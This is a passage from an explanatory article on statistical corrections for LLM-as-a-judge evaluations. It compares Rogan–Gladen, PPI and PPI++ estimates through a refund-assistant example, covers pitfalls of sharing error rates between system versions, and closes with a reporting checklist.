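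|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.5 | 6.9 | 80% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.1 | 8.0 | 46% |
| PPI | 4.4 | 5.7 | 58% |
| PPI++ | 4.1 | 5.2 | 65% |

With labels from the right period, PPI++ is the most precise method and Rogan–Gladen the least. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. It also proves that no standard method beats a well-tuned PPI++ on pass/fail labels.

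The gap is widest for weak judges. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using two LLM judges and human votes on 10% of the comparisons, which was fewer than 50 per pair of models. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. The Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 100.

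The last column of the table reverses the ranking. PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on labelled and unlabelled replies. The judge's pass rate was 2 points too high in the autumn, so PPI subtracts 2 points in January too. But the January pass rate is 14 points too high, because there are many more bad replies for the judge to miss.

Rogan–Gladen avoids this mistake because it uses only the two error rates from the labelled sample, not the sample's pass rate. This also makes it less precise when the mix hasn't changed, because the pass rate of a random sample is then useful information. Lee and colleagues simulated a true pass rate of 50% while varying the pass rate among labelled outputs from 25% to 75%. PPI became biased as the labelled pass rate moved away from 50%, but Rogan–Gladen did not.

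Their result holds when the number of bad outputs changes, but not necessarily when new kinds of bad output appear, because these can change the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring error rates separately for different kinds of output, such as long and short replies, then combining the corrected results.

The shop should therefore label a fresh random sample and use PPI++ whenever it needs a reliable figure. Between samples, it can use the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates as a rough warning that something has changed.

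### Comparing two versions of the assistant

Suppose the shop tries a new version of its assistant in January. The judge passes 60% of 10,000 replies from the old version and 70% of 10,000 from the new one. If the shop uses the same error rates for both, the corrected rates are 46% and 62%, a gain of 15 points.

The margin on this gain is only about 4 points, much less than the 12 points on the old version's rate alone. The specificity in the numerator of the correction is the same for both versions and cancels out, which leaves

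difference in true rates = difference in judged rates / J = 0.10 / 0.65 = 0.154

Sharing the error rates requires no new labels and seems to give a precise result, but it assumes that the judge is equally good at grading both versions.

Suppose instead that the new version has replaced many outright promises with vague ones, and the judge catches only 50% of its bad replies. Its true pass rate is then (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 44%, slightly below the old version's 46%. The shop would have reported a 15-point gain, with a small margin of error, for a version that makes more forbidden promises.

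Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses this problem. If an evaluator borrows the error rates measured on one system to correct another system's pass rate, the result is wrong by

[p × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − p) × (difference in specificity)] / J

where p is the second system's true pass rate, each difference is its own rate minus the borrowed one, and J comes from the borrowed rates. The error therefore grows as 1/J. In the refund example it is [0 − 0.56 × (0.50 − 0.70)] / 0.65, or 17 points.

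Fiedler found the same failure in real data, using MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. On biology questions, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3 (95% intervals in brackets):

| Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers | Difference in J |
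|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. These are the estimates of its lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
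| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, labels from both models | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

When Mistral Large was the judge, correcting its verdicts with the same error rates for both models made a wrong result almost three times as large. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's, so its raw verdicts favoured the wrong model. The shared correction divided the raw difference between the models by 0.38. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so a correction with shared error rates always leaves the same model ahead.

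Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals were too wide to be useful, even with twice as many labels. PPI++ identified the right winner with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overestimated the lead, and one of its two intervals did not contain the true value.

Most evaluators would reject a judge with a J as low as the 0.09 seen here. But the shared correction also failed on maths questions, where the judges were better. The two models were practically tied there (0.3 points apart). With Gemma 4 31B as judge, J was 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.6 that excluded a tie.

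So failing to find a difference in J doesn't make it safe to use one set of error rates for both versions. If the refund shop labelled 75 replies from each version, the interval for the difference in J would run from about −0.43 to 0.03. Because this interval includes zero, the shop could easily conclude that the versions can share error rates, even though the true difference is −0.20.

Using the same customer messages for both versions would not solve the problem either, because a new system can write in a style that the judge scores incorrectly. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this "transport failure". It recommends checking each system against a small human-labelled sample of its own outputs, and recalibrating or declining to report an absolute level if the corrected scores are wrong on average.

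With 200 random labels from each version, PPI++ would typically show a change of about −2 points, with a margin of 8. The shop would learn that it has no evidence of an improvement, which is much more useful than false confidence in a 15-point gain.

Judge scores need this correction even when they agree well with human scores. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo used 860 student essays on four topics, with nearly the same average score from trained raters on each topic. The average score of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with human scores in one labelled sample. Yet a standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored one of them too generously. After a PPI correction with 30 human-scored essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant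 (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the corrected test with 300 different random samples, and it gave a false alarm 5% of the time, as it should.

### When human labels alone are better

If the shop has to label 200 January replies anyway, it could report the human pass rate and skip the judge. This is a good objection to the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gave a wider margin of error than the human labels alone in both periods.

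Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction does better. With many labels and an unlimited number of judged outputs, it is more precise than the same number of human labels only if

p(1 − p) > [ (1 − p) × Sp(1 − Sp) + p × Se(1 − Se) ] / J²

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the corrected pass rate to be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If both are 0.90, the corrected rate is more precise when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. The shop's first judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, at best gives a corrected rate as precise as the human-only estimate, and only at a pass rate of 57%. The corrected rate from its second judge is never more precise than the human-only estimate.

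None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The Rogan–Gladen correction is therefore most useful when fresh labels are unavailable and is otherwise a weak choice.

The objection is much less convincing against PPI++, because its weight shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative. Its gain depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's labels and people's. If people label m of N outputs, those labels are worth about

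m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

labels without a judge. For the shop's second judge in the autumn, ρ² was 0.46, so 200 labels plus 10,000 judged replies were worth about 363 human labels.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same relationship to plan a study. With 65 human labels and 2,000 judged outputs, the estimate is as precise as one from 200 human labels alone if ρ² is 0.70. However many outputs the judge grades, the evaluator needs at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of human labels, which is 60 here. For the refund judge the minimum is 108, so it can reduce the shop's human labelling by at most a little under half.

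Kim also suggests collecting more human labels for the kinds of output where the judge predicts them poorly. In one example, half of the outputs have a ρ² of 0.8 and the other half 0.3, and the cheapest design takes 33 human labels from the first half and 61 from the second. This saves at most about 13% compared with equal sampling in the cases Kim calculated.

Small evaluations gain little from a judge. Arawjo calculates that with 30 human labels, 300 judged outputs and a ρ² of 0.4, the judge adds the equivalent of only 17 labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and to use the human labels alone if it is below 0.2. This seems reasonable, although a team that already runs a judge for other purposes might accept a smaller gain. The figures assume random sampling and labels that the team has not used to tune the judge. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 labels for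 each system in a comparison.

### What a report should state

Fiedler and Arawjo both end with checklists for reports. Together they ask for most of the following:

- the raw judged rate, the corrected rate and the name of the correction
- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings
- the number of human labels, which system and period they come from, how the evaluator sampled them, and whether anyone used them to tune the judge
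- who gave the labels, how well they agreed, how they settled disagreements, and how many outputs had no single right answer
- sensitivity, specificity and J, each with an interval, and ρ² if the correction is PPI
- for a comparison, these figures for each system separately, with the difference in J and its interval
- the interval around the final result, how the evaluator calculated it, and which sources of uncertainty it includes

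The method for calculating the interval matters when the sample is small. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, but Arawjo found that most bootstrap intervals are too narrow when there are fewer than 100 outputs.

If J is low or differs between systems, the report should also make a weaker claim. Fiedler warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate in these cases.

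For January, the shop could write: "The judge passed 60% of 10,000 replies. Two people labelled a separate random sample of 200 replies from the same month and passed 92 of them. On that sample, the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 (95% interval 0.88 to 0.98) and its specificity was 0.70 (0.61 to 0.78). Using PPI++, we estimate that 46% of January's replies made no forbidden promise (41% to 52%)."
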